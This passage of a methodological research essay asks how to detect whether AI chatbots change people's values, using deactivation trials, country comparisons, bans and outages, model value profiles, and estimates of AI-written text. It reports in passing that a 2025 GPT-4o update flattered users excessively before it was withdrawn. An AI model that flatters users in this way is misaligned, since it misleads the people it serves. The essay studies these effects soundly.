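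Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied this design to AI. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and that group saw more of other people in person. Two weeks after the two-week group was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

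Some participants said they had asked friends or relatives for help they would normally have sought from AI. Chatbots might therefore affect values partly by replacing conversations with other people, whatever advice the chatbots give. A deactivation trial would capture both this effect and the effect of the advice. Zhao and colleagues measured well-being, social contact and work, but their listed outcomes do not include values.

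Even with a values questionnaire, a trial of this size could detect only fairly large effects. The loneliness result has a standard error of about 0.045 SD, so the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 SD on an outcome measured equally often and well. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). And since the trial included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, its results are weak evidence about those who would refuse.

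### Comparing countries

Another approach is to check whether values changed more in countries where more people use AI. But adoption is likely to be higher in countries that are richer, better educated and more open to new things, and their values may already have been changing differently. In the invented example below, AI has no effect on values.

| Country | Openness in 2022 | Adults using AI in 2026 | Change in openness, 2018–2022 | Change in openness, 2022–2026 |
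|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 4.2 | 32% | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| C | 4.4 | 44% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| D | 4.6 | 56% | +0.06 | +0.06 |

In each country, openness in 2022 determines both how many people take up AI and how fast openness rises afterwards, while AI use itself has no effect on openness. Between 2022 and 2026, Country D's score rises by 0.06 points more than Country A's, and its AI use is 36 percentage points higher. A line through the four countries would still imply that going from no users to universal use raises openness by 0.06/0.36, or 0.17 points (about 0.2 SD).

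Difference-in-differences would remove D's higher starting score but still attribute its faster rise to AI. That would be a mistake, because the 2018 to 2022 column shows the same gaps opening before people had chatbots. In real data, the pandemic would make the changes in those years a poor guide to later ones.

Prior values could also hide a real effect. If openness in Country D had been near the highest level people ever report, it might have risen less than in Country A even if AI was increasing it.

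Even if adoption had nothing to do with prior values, there are too few countries to detect AI's effect by comparing them. Suppose that AI shifts its users' values by 0.1 SD and that adoption typically differs between countries by 15 percentage points. AI would then make countries' average changes differ by only about 0.015 SD. If national events make those changes vary by 0.1 SD, and each country surveys 1,500 people before and after, the correlation between adoption and value change would be about 0.14. A researcher would need more than 400 countries, about twice as many as exist, to detect it 80% of the time. With 30 countries, she could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more.

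### Bans, outages and sudden changes

Governments and companies sometimes change people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to those people's values. This can create a natural experiment, in which the affected people resemble the unaffected ones more closely than AI users resemble non-users.

| Event | Duration | People affected | Could they avoid it? | Usefulness for studying values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
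| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | about four weeks | everyone in Italy | yes, quickly | poor, too short |
| Countries without official access | years | whole populations | partly, and some have other chatbots | poor, no similar comparison group |
| Outages | usually hours | users of one service | yes, by switching or waiting | almost none |
| School or employer rollouts | months or years | pupils or staff | yes, by using AI at home | good if start dates are random |
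| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | days | ChatGPT users worldwide | by using another model or service | poor, too short |

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, those in Italy became about 50% less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban, but the difference then disappeared.

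Italians seem to have found ways around the ChatGPT ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% that week. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

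None of this research measured values, and a national survey would have had little chance of finding an effect. If a tenth of Italian adults had been using ChatGPT every week, and losing access had shifted their values by 0.05 SD, the national average would have shifted by 0.005 SD. Detecting that would have taken two surveys of nearly a million people each. A study limited to users would need fewer people, but it would also need a suitable comparison group. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared Italian developers with French or Portuguese ones, warns that differences in who uses the site in each country could bias its estimates.

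Countries with longer restrictions on ChatGPT also differ more in other ways from countries that allow it. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Russia and North Korea among the countries that had banned ChatGPT before Italy. Their governments also control much of what people read, and Russia has been at war. China has its own chatbots, so comparing it with a country that uses ChatGPT would at best compare different kinds of AI. Metaxa and Engler report that Chinese models such as DeepSeek refuse about a third of requests on topics politically sensitive in China.

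Lifting a restriction may not change much either. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave Chinese internet users tools to get around censorship. Access alone did not increase the users' demand for uncensored information. Their political beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use that access.

Chatbot outages are too short to change people's values, but they could reveal whether respondents are using chatbots to answer surveys. If some are, an outage during an online survey should delay some answers or make them sound more human. A sudden change in average scores that lasted only as long as the outage would suggest that AI had been filling in questionnaires.

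Schools and employers offer better opportunities because they may introduce AI in stages and keep it for years. If 80 schools agreed to take part, researchers could draw lots to decide which 40 start this year and which start next year. With 100 pupils from each school, there would be 4,000 in each group. Pupils at the same school influence one another. If 2% of the variation in how their values change lies between schools, the design effect is

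1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

With a correlation of 0.7 between pupils' earlier and later scores, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.08 SD. The real difference might well be smaller, because many pupils in the waiting schools would already use chatbots at home, and a tool for homework or office tasks may give little advice on personal matters. If schools or firms choose their own start dates, the early ones may have more ambitious leaders, which is the same problem as in the comparison of countries.

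### When the model changes

A change in a model's behaviour affects everyone who uses it, including people who never notice. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users excessively. Researchers could in principle have compared ChatGPT users with users of other chatbots before the update, while it was live and after it was withdrawn.

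A few days of flattery would probably have had a tiny effect on users' values. If it moved them by 0.02 SD, detecting the difference would have taken panels of about 23,500 people on each service, even with simple random samples. Those people would also have had to answer a values questionnaire shortly before an event that nobody outside OpenAI could foresee.

Longer-lasting changes to AI models would be more useful if researchers knew when they happened. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies do not always announce these changes, and that nobody can find out later how an old version would have answered a new question. Their AI Watchman project therefore asks models the same questions every week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1 began refusing more requests about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion a month later, but only for about a week.

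The increase in refusals about abortion came while the Texas legislature was debating restrictions on abortion medication. If Texans' views had changed that month, the debate would have been a more obvious cause than the change in the model. A model change made when there was no major news on the topic would be a better natural experiment.

### A political forum after ChatGPT's release

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 was an abrupt change. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied almost 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before the launch with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

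The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases with those used by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 points toward the liberal end, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved the same distance toward the conservative end. The shift is tiny on the full scale, but most comments score so close to zero that a shift of this size would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and toxic.

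Wang and colleagues think people were using ChatGPT to write replies that echoed the comment they were answering. Since people mostly talk to others on their own side, this would make each side's comments more partisan. The evidence is weak because the researchers could not reliably identify AI-written comments. They counted a comment as AI-assisted if it was among the 30% that a detector rated least likely to be written by a human. But the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, even though three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT existed.

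The study's classification of authors may also have produced some or all of the polarisation. It labelled authors liberal or conservative by their average score from June to November 2021, a period that includes the three "before" months of the comparison year. An author with no real leaning could, for example, have averaged −0.010 in those months by chance.

| Expected average score | September–November | December–February | Change |
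|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, comparison year | −0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |
| 2022–23, ChatGPT year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study would label this author liberal, and subtracting the changes gives 0 − 0.010 = −0.010. He would seem to have become more liberal after ChatGPT's launch, although his only change was to stop being unusually liberal a year earlier. The same regression to the mean would make authors labelled conservative seem more conservative. The effect would be strongest among people who comment rarely, since chance affects their averages most. Wang and colleagues found a shift about four times larger among less active liberal authors than among active ones, and took this as a sign that the less active authors were using ChatGPT.

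To check for other causes, the study repeated its analysis with false launch dates one year, six months and three weeks before the real one, and found no polarisation at any of them. The three-week test may miss other causes, though, because the months used to classify commenters fall on both sides of that date in 2021. Classifying commenters only by what they wrote before September 2021 would be a better test.

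The decline in hostility does not have this problem, because the researchers did not sort authors by how hostile they were. But the United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022 and had none the year before, so hostility may have fallen because the campaign ended.

Even a real shift on the forum would not show that anyone's values had changed. Wang and colleagues say their results concern what people posted, not what they believed. Someone who uses ChatGPT to sharpen a comment may hold the same opinion as before. If their opinion did change, that would still be a change in a political attitude rather than a value.

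### Comparing users in the same place

People in the same town share prices, elections and news. If the values of heavy AI users changed by 0.10 SD after 2022 and those of light users in the same town changed by 0.02 SD, anything that affected both groups equally cannot explain the 0.08 SD gap. Comparing people of the same age, education and earlier values would be better still, but this would still miss any influence of AI that reached both groups equally.

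However, shared events do not affect everyone equally. Hannes and colleagues reported that, in the Australian panel, the pandemic changed people's values more if they feared it. If anxious people also turn to chatbots for reassurance, a war or recession could create a gap in values between heavy and light users even if AI had no effect.

Parallel trends before 2022 would not rule this out. The Australians' values were stable for three years and then changed within months, so a test of earlier trends would have given no warning.

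Researchers can also look at outcomes that AI should not affect, known as negative controls. In Italy, Kreitmeir and Raschky checked whether the ban changed how often developers added collaborators or made a project public, tasks for which ChatGPT is of little use. It did not, which makes a general disruption such as a holiday a less likely reason for the fall in software releases. (They also counted edits to projects' wikis, a less convincing control because ChatGPT can write documentation.)

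A useful negative control for a study of values would be an outcome that a rival cause, such as inflation, affects but AI does not. One candidate is whether a household has fallen behind on its heating bills. If this became more common among light AI users than among heavy users, inflation affected the two groups differently and might explain part of the gap in their values.

A different test uses a product that attracts people similar to AI users but should not affect their values. Suppose smartwatch buyers' values also moved 0.08 SD further than those of other people of the same age and income, whether or not the buyers used AI. The gap between heavy and light AI users would then probably reflect the kind of person who adopts new technology.

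### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

No survey can measure every rival cause, but a researcher can calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain her result. If it moves the people it affects by γ, and affects a share p₁ of heavy AI users and p₀ of light users, it creates a false gap of

bias = γ × (p₁ − p₀)

Regularly watching political videos moved people by 0.1 SD in Chmel and colleagues' experiment. At that effect size, videos would explain the whole 0.08 SD gap between heavy and light AI users only if the share of regular viewers were 80 percentage points higher among heavy users, for example 90% compared with 10%. If the shares were 60% and 40%, videos would explain 0.02 SD.

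A much smaller hidden cause could make the result inconclusive. If the gap has a standard error of 0.03 SD, it must exceed 1.96 × 0.03, or 0.059 SD, to be statistically significant. A hidden cause that accounted for just over 0.02 SD of the gap would bring the remainder below that threshold. Political videos could account for that much if the difference in viewing were a little over 20 percentage points.

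| Effect of the hidden cause on people it reaches | Difference in reach that makes the gap non-significant | Difference in reach that explains the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 42 points | impossible |
| 0.1 SD | 21 points | 80 points |
| 0.2 SD | 11 points | 40 points |

The experiments on social media suggest that the first two rows are the most realistic for a few weeks or months of use. Years of use could have a larger effect. Several hidden causes could add up if they shifted values in the same direction. They could also offset AI's influence and hide it.

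Measuring the most likely alternative causes is better than guessing their strength. Researchers who survey a panel about AI use could also ask how much political video people watch, whether they have struggled to pay bills and how worried they are about war. Adjusting for these answers would remove some of the bias, but it could also remove part of AI's effect. For example, if chatbots write the scripts of the videos people watch, some of the videos' influence is due to AI.

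## Can the direction of a value shift point to AI as its cause?

A gap between the values of heavy and light AI users could have many causes. The direction of the gap might distinguish between them, though its size does not. If language models have a recognisable value profile and influence the people who consult them, those people's values should move towards that profile. There is no particular reason to expect a war or a rise in prices to move them the same way.

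Many societies were already moving roughly towards the values that AI models express, so a population can move closer to the models without being influenced by them. The direction of a shift is good evidence of AI influence only when such influence would be expected to cause a change that the earlier trend would not.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

The simplest way to measure a model's profile is to give it a questionnaire written for people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reproduces several versions of the instructions for the Portrait Values Questionnaire. One asks the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its preferences, and another asks how well each portrait fits the values typical of its responses. The model rates each portrait from 1 to 6, and researchers can score the ratings as they would a person's. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026)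 places models on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking each model ten survey questions under many wordings of the surrounding instructions, then converting the answers into coordinates with the same procedure used for countries.

Two well-known early audits from 2023, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, compared models' answers with American polls and international surveys, respectively. Companies have since replaced the models those audits tested.

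Models often answer questionnaires in ways that people do not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. Many questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I enjoy surprises" and "I avoid surprises". People who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models that agreed with one tended to agree with the other (+0.61 to +0.81).

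Subtracting a model's average rating, as analysts do for people, would remove a general tendency to agree, but the adjusted scores could still be poor predictors of what the model writes elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues also cite STONIC, a benchmark that measured models' values both with a questionnaire and by having the models complete everyday situations. The two methods' rankings of the same model's values had a median correlation of only 0.04.

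### Extracting values from conversations

Researchers can instead look for values in what models write to their users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, started from 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. A language model then labelled the considerations that seemed to guide each reply. For example, if someone complained that their role at work did not suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

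This produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The method usefully measures what people actually read, but the most common labels describe how to do a task well, not how to rank family against a career. To get a direction comparable to a values survey, a researcher would have to select the conversations in which such goals conflict and sort their labels into Schwartz's groups.

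The labels also depend on which model assigns them. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which examined the morals that people and models drew from stories, Gemini detected Schwartz's values considerably more often than another model in the same texts. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked for Huang and colleagues, but another model could still leave out a label that is accurate.

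### Where recent models sit

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The researchers sent each model 150,000 queries, converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, and measured each model's distance from the average respondent. The human benchmark was 0.53. GPT-5 was at 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.51, but Claude Opus 4.6 was at only 0.61.

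Zhang and colleagues also sorted the respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 models they class as closed-source were closest to one type, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of respondents. They take this as a sign that advanced models share a narrow core of values. However, six of the nine came from OpenAI, so the count overstates how much companies agree. The scores also depend on how the researchers mapped the survey's questions onto Schwartz's values.

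*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined advice instead. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 0.82 points for India and 1.85 for Nigeria. For Japan it was −0.43, so the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers.

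The sizes of these gaps are doubtful, because a rating of advice and a survey answer are not on the same scale. For example, the study compared advice about an arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce. The Nigerian figure is probably too high, because the prompts were all in English and one version did not name the country, so the models had little to distinguish those users from Americans.

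### The test as an angle

To apply the directional test, a researcher draws two arrows from the population's earlier position, one to the model's position and one to the population's later position. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the population moved straight towards the model, 0 if it moved at right angles to that line, and −1 if it moved directly away:

cos θ = (c · m) / (|c| × |m|)

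Here c is the population's change, m is the arrow to the model, and |c| and |m| are the lengths of these arrows. To get c · m, she multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. Both axes should be in standard deviations (SDs), because stretching one would change the angle.

Suppose that the first coordinate is secular-rational values and the second is self-expression values, both in tenths of an SD. The model lies in the direction (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1, and the population has changed by (0.5, 0.1) since chatbots arrived. Then

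cos θ = (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) / √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.46 / 0.51 = 0.90

The angle is about 26°, which looks like a close match. But if the trend before chatbots would have produced a change of (0.5, 0) anyway, only the 0.1 on the second axis is new.

| | Movement | Cosine with the model's direction | Distance moved towards the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Change the old trend predicts | (0.5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
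| Unexplained change | (0, 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The old trend alone has a cosine of 0.80, so the high cosine for the whole change is weak evidence of AI influence. The unexplained part accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.46 units that the population moved towards the model. It is also tiny in absolute terms, since a change of 0.1 units is 0.01 SD. Detecting a change of that size would take two surveys of about 235,000 people each.

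Small errors in the predicted trend can remove most of the remaining evidence. If the population without AI would have moved by 0.55 rather than 0.5 on the first axis, the unexplained change becomes (−0.05, 0.1), and the distance it covers towards the model falls from 0.06 to 0.02.

Sampling error affects the angle too. With two surveys of 1,500 people and a design effect of 1.5, the change on each axis has a standard error of about 0.045 SD, nearly as large as the whole change in the example, so the measured direction would be mostly chance. For an unexplained shift of 0.2 SD, the typical error in the angle would be about 13°, even if the researcher knew the old trend exactly. On a map with two axes, a randomly chosen direction also has a one-in-seven chance of falling within 26° of any given direction.

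The test does have a statistical advantage. If the researcher fixes the model's direction before seeing the data, she tests one hypothesis instead of one for each of ten values.

### A match without any influence

The old trend in the example is realistic, because populations that grow richer and better educated have tended to become more secular and self-expressive. Models seem to lean the same way, which also makes it hard to judge how well they capture cultural change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) therefore checks whether models' accounts of 40 countries follow the actual timing of each country's changes or just a general pattern of modernisation.

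A population and a model can also become more alike because the model follows the population. Companies train new models on recent text and on people's ratings of answers. If a country became more individualist in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, a model released in 2026 might reflect that. A researcher who used the 2026 model's profile would find that the population had moved towards it, even though the population had influenced the model. She should instead use the profile of the models people were using before and during the shift.

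### Which profile should the test use?

Changing the question can move a model's measured position enough to reverse the predicted direction of a value shift. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. They counted how often the models chose the more secular or more emancipative option, where "emancipative" means favouring autonomy, choice, equality and voice over obedience.

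| Role given to the model | Share of secular or emancipative choices |
|---|---|
| Acting as the person's agent | 57% |
| Choosing on the person's behalf | 62% |
| Advising the person | 67% |
| Judging someone else's behaviour | 80% |

If people chose those options 65% of the time, the models would fall on one side of the population when judging behaviour and on the other when acting as agents. Nobody has given the benchmark to people, so the true human figure is unknown. The order of the options may also have affected the results. Where the researchers could identify the secular or emancipative option automatically, it came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that tended to pick the second option would have looked more emancipative than it was.

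The ranking of models was more stable than their scores. For emancipative choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role and GPT-5 was always in the bottom quarter, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing certain models with each other than for locating a model relative to a population.

The language people write in can also affect the advice they get. When users named their country, Jeripity Venkata found that writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no significant difference for GPT-5.4. Researchers should therefore predict the direction of an AI-driven shift in a country from the advice given by the models its people use most, in the language they use with chatbots.

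Models also adapt to individual users. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often expressed the same values as the user, such as authenticity when the user appealed to authenticity. It strongly resisted users' values in only 3.0% of conversations. If a model moved halfway towards each user on every value, the direction from user to model would stay the same but the distance would halve. If it matched each user's values completely, the test would predict no shift towards a common profile.

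### When a model's push differs from its profile

Even an accurate profile of a model's values may not match the direction in which the model moves people. A model could give high ratings to portraits of caring people and still, when someone asks for help with a career decision, spend most of its reply on salary and promotion. Rahman and colleagues instructed the models in their experiment not to advocate any value, yet users moved mainly towards self-enhancement. Teng and colleagues' chatbot could push people towards either leniency or strictness, depending on its instructions.

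It would be better to measure the push directly, in a randomised trial of ordinary use like those described earlier, and use the resulting change in values as the arrow m. The trial would have to run for months, because a temporary shift during one conversation may differ in direction from the accumulated effect of a year's use.

### Keeping records of past outputs

All these versions of the test require knowing how models behaved while people's values were changing. Researchers can't reconstruct this later for most commercial systems, because companies change them, sometimes without notice. Metaxa and Engler add that the filters and default instructions around a model also affect its answers. Since 2024, ChatGPT and several competitors have added memory features that use what a person said in earlier chats. A test account with no history may therefore get different advice from someone who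 has used the service for two years.

Researchers can keep copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and question them again in ten years. That would preserve the models but not the settings and memories of the services that used them. Donated chat histories preserve real replies, but only to questions the donors happened to ask. Two donors' replies are hard to compare if one asked about a marriage and the other about a job.

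AI Watchman, the monitoring project that detected changes in refusals about Israel and abortion, avoids this problem by asking the same questions each time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, in English and Chinese, and records whether they refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

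These records can show when a model changed what it will discuss, but not which values it favors. A model could repeat every passage and still tell all its users to put their careers first. To collect the information a directional test needs, a similar project would have to ask for advice on the same dilemmas at regular intervals, in several languages and on each major service. It should store the full replies, with the date and exact model version, so that later researchers can score them with better methods.

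Such a project would gain little from asking a model the identical question many times. The models Didenko and colleagues tested typically gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time at the lowest randomness setting. Varying the wording, the order of the options and the details of the user would reveal far more about how stable the profile is.

### Predictions that other causes would not share

Evidence for AI's influence would be strongest where a model's profile runs against the existing trend. Japan may be such a case. If its people had been growing more individualist and the models gave them group-oriented advice, AI should slow or reverse the trend. In India, the same models should speed up a trend towards individualism. If the two countries moved towards the models from opposite sides, modernisation would not explain it, though a separate event in Japan still could.

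An unusual combination of changes would also help identify AI as the cause. Jeripity Venkata found that the models' advice was strongly individualist about marriage and women's careers, but when an employee considered challenging a manager, it was slightly more deferential than the survey answers predicted. If this pattern holds, heavy users should become more independent in family life and more deferential at work. Few other causes are likely to produce both changes. However, the finding about managers comes from a single dilemma, so researchers should confirm it with other dilemmas before looking for the pattern in a population.

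Comparing users of different models in the same country removes any trend that both groups share. Suppose that the old trend moves everyone by (0.5, 0), that model A adds (0, 0.1) and that model B adds (0, −0.05). The difference between the two groups' changes is

(0.5, 0.1) − (0.5, −0.05) = (0, 0.15)

The researcher can compare this with the difference between the two models' profiles, without estimating the trend. She should first check that the models differ. Didenko and colleagues found that two products in their test, YandexGPT and Alice AI LLM, gave identical answers to every scenario both could answer.

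People choose their chatbots, so the two groups may already have been changing differently. The comparison would be more convincing if employers or schools had assigned the models, preferably at random. It would also need a large sample. If two models differ by 0.5 SD on some value and users move a tenth of the way toward their own model, the groups will end up 0.05 SD further apart. With a correlation of 0.7 between earlier and later scores and a design effect of 1.5, detecting that difference would require a panel with about 5,600 users of each model.

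Records of past outputs would let researchers compare when the models changed with when their users did. Suppose that model A's advice became more collectivist in March, while model B's stayed the same. If only A's users then began to move in that direction, a long-standing difference between the two groups would be unlikely to explain it. If A's users had begun to move before March, the change in the model could not have started the shift.

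## What can texts show when machines write many of them?

Few surveys measured the same people's values before and after they began to use AI. Books, newspapers and web pages survive from every year, so researchers also look for changes in values in the words people wrote. Until recently, they could assume that a person had chosen those words. Language models now write or edit a large share of new text, so its vocabulary can change even when nobody's values do. (AI-written survey answers cause the same problem for questionnaires.)

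### Reading values from words

The simplest method is to choose words that express a value and count how often they occur each year. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield did this in 2013 with Google Books, a collection of millions of scanned volumes. Between 1800 and 2000, "choose" and "get" became more common in American books, while "obliged" and "give" became less common. Greenfield took this as a sign that Americans had grown more individualist as they moved to cities. Other researchers count all the words on a list, such as one that groups moral words under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

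Word counts ignore context, but word embeddings partly capture it. A program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words with similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can train the program separately on each decade's texts and check whether "work", for example, has moved closer to "fulfilment" or to "duty". Garg and colleagues (2018) found that how closely twentieth-century American texts associated an occupation with women broadly followed the share of its workers who were women. Embeddings can therefore pick up social change, though this study measured stereotypes about jobs rather than values.

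With both methods, a change in the collection can look like a change in people. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds showed in 2015 that scientific works made up a growing part of Google Books during the twentieth century. Scientists rarely write "obliged", so the word would have become less common in the collection even if novelists used it as often as ever. Google Books also counts each book once, however many people read it.

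### How machine text changes a count

AI-written text alters the mix in the same way. Suppose that people use the word "independence" 100 times per million words and language models use it 180 times. The frequency in a collection of texts is then

f = (1 − m)h + ma

A word's observed frequency is f = (1 − m)h + ma, where h is its frequency in text that people write, a is its frequency in AI text, and m is AI's share of all words. If h is 100 and a is 180, f rises from 100 to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 180 = 124 when m rises from 0 to 30%. The word becomes 24% more common even though people use it as often as before. If people's own use fell to 90 over the same period, f would still rise to 117.

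A researcher who knows m and a can work backwards to what people wrote:

h = (f − ma) / (1 − m)

The estimate of people's own frequency depends heavily on m, the share of words that AI wrote. If the observed frequency is 124, people's own frequency is 118 when m is 10%, 110 when m is 20%, and 96 when m is 33%. The same observed frequency could therefore mean that people came to use the word considerably more or slightly less.

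### How much text do machines write?

Most estimates rely on detectors, which are programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share they flag is also a mixture:

flagged = ms + (1 − m)e

In this equation, m is AI's share of pages, s is the share of AI pages that the detector correctly flags, and e is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 20% of all pages, including 70% of AI pages and 5% of human pages, then m is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 23%.

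Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English, 17% for pages with no English, and about 6% for pages on .edu and .gov sites.

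To measure false alarms, they ran the detectors on 30 snapshots of the web from before 2022, when people wrote almost everything. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In tests on labelled texts, it caught only 36% of AI writing in other languages. A second detector checked pages containing English, but by the researchers' estimate it did barely better than chance on real web pages. The result therefore depends mostly on one detector, and the error range they report (22.9% to 24.4%) is probably too narrow.

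Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same detector and archive but flagged only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors, but that explains little of the difference. If the detector catches about 73% of AI-written English, as it did in the tests that Visokay and colleagues used, and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, their estimate of 33% implies that it flagged roughly 27% of pages, so the two teams must have applied it differently. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, while Bestvater and colleagues used all the text in the body of each page. The teams also chose different thresholds for flagging a page. Until someone works out which of these choices explains the difference, AI's share of English pages could be anywhere from a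 tenth to a third.

The share is higher among new pages, which matter most for studying recent change. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages give a date and that these are not a random selection.

Newspapers seem to contain less AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied Pangram's detector to 186,000 online articles from summer 2025 and flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about a tenth of those flags would be mistakes. At three national papers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times more likely than news articles to contain AI text. This complicates research on values, because writers use opinion pieces to argue about what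 matters.

Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. They had a model write sample reviews, measured its word frequencies, and calculated what mixture of human and AI text would produce the frequencies in the real reviews, without judging any review individually. The estimates are old, and the method depends on how closely the sample reviews resemble what people get from chatbots. Two studies of this kind gave different estimates of AI use in the same computer-science abstracts, 35% and 18%.

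### Estimating the machine share from excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method epidemiologists used during the pandemic to estimate the death toll, which compared all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The adapted method needed neither a detector nor sample AI texts.

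Researchers collected 15.1 million English abstracts (the summaries that open scientific papers) from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it each year, then projected the 2021-to-2022 trend forward to get an expected share for 2024. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

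To see whether such jumps were normal, they repeated the calculation for earlier years. In 2021 they found 190 words with a large excess, nearly all of them about the pandemic. In 2024 they found 454, most of them stylistic words such as "crucial" and "showcasing". A new disease or discovery would not lead scientists in every field to start using such words.

Finally, Kobak and colleagues combined words into two groups. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 fairly rare style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and the share with at least one of ten common words was 13.4 points higher. They averaged the two figures and concluded that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

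This is a minimum because some AI-assisted abstracts contain none of the chosen words, and others contain words their authors would have used anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate. If f, h and a are now the shares of documents that contain a word, the mixture equation gives

m = (f − h) / (a − h)

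If a fraction f of texts contain a word, and h is the fraction expected without AI, the AI-assisted share m depends on a, the fraction of AI-assisted texts that contain the word. Nobody knows a, but it cannot be more than 1, so m must be at least (f − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, were AI-assisted. If the test instead counts texts containing any word from a set so large that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one, a is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share.

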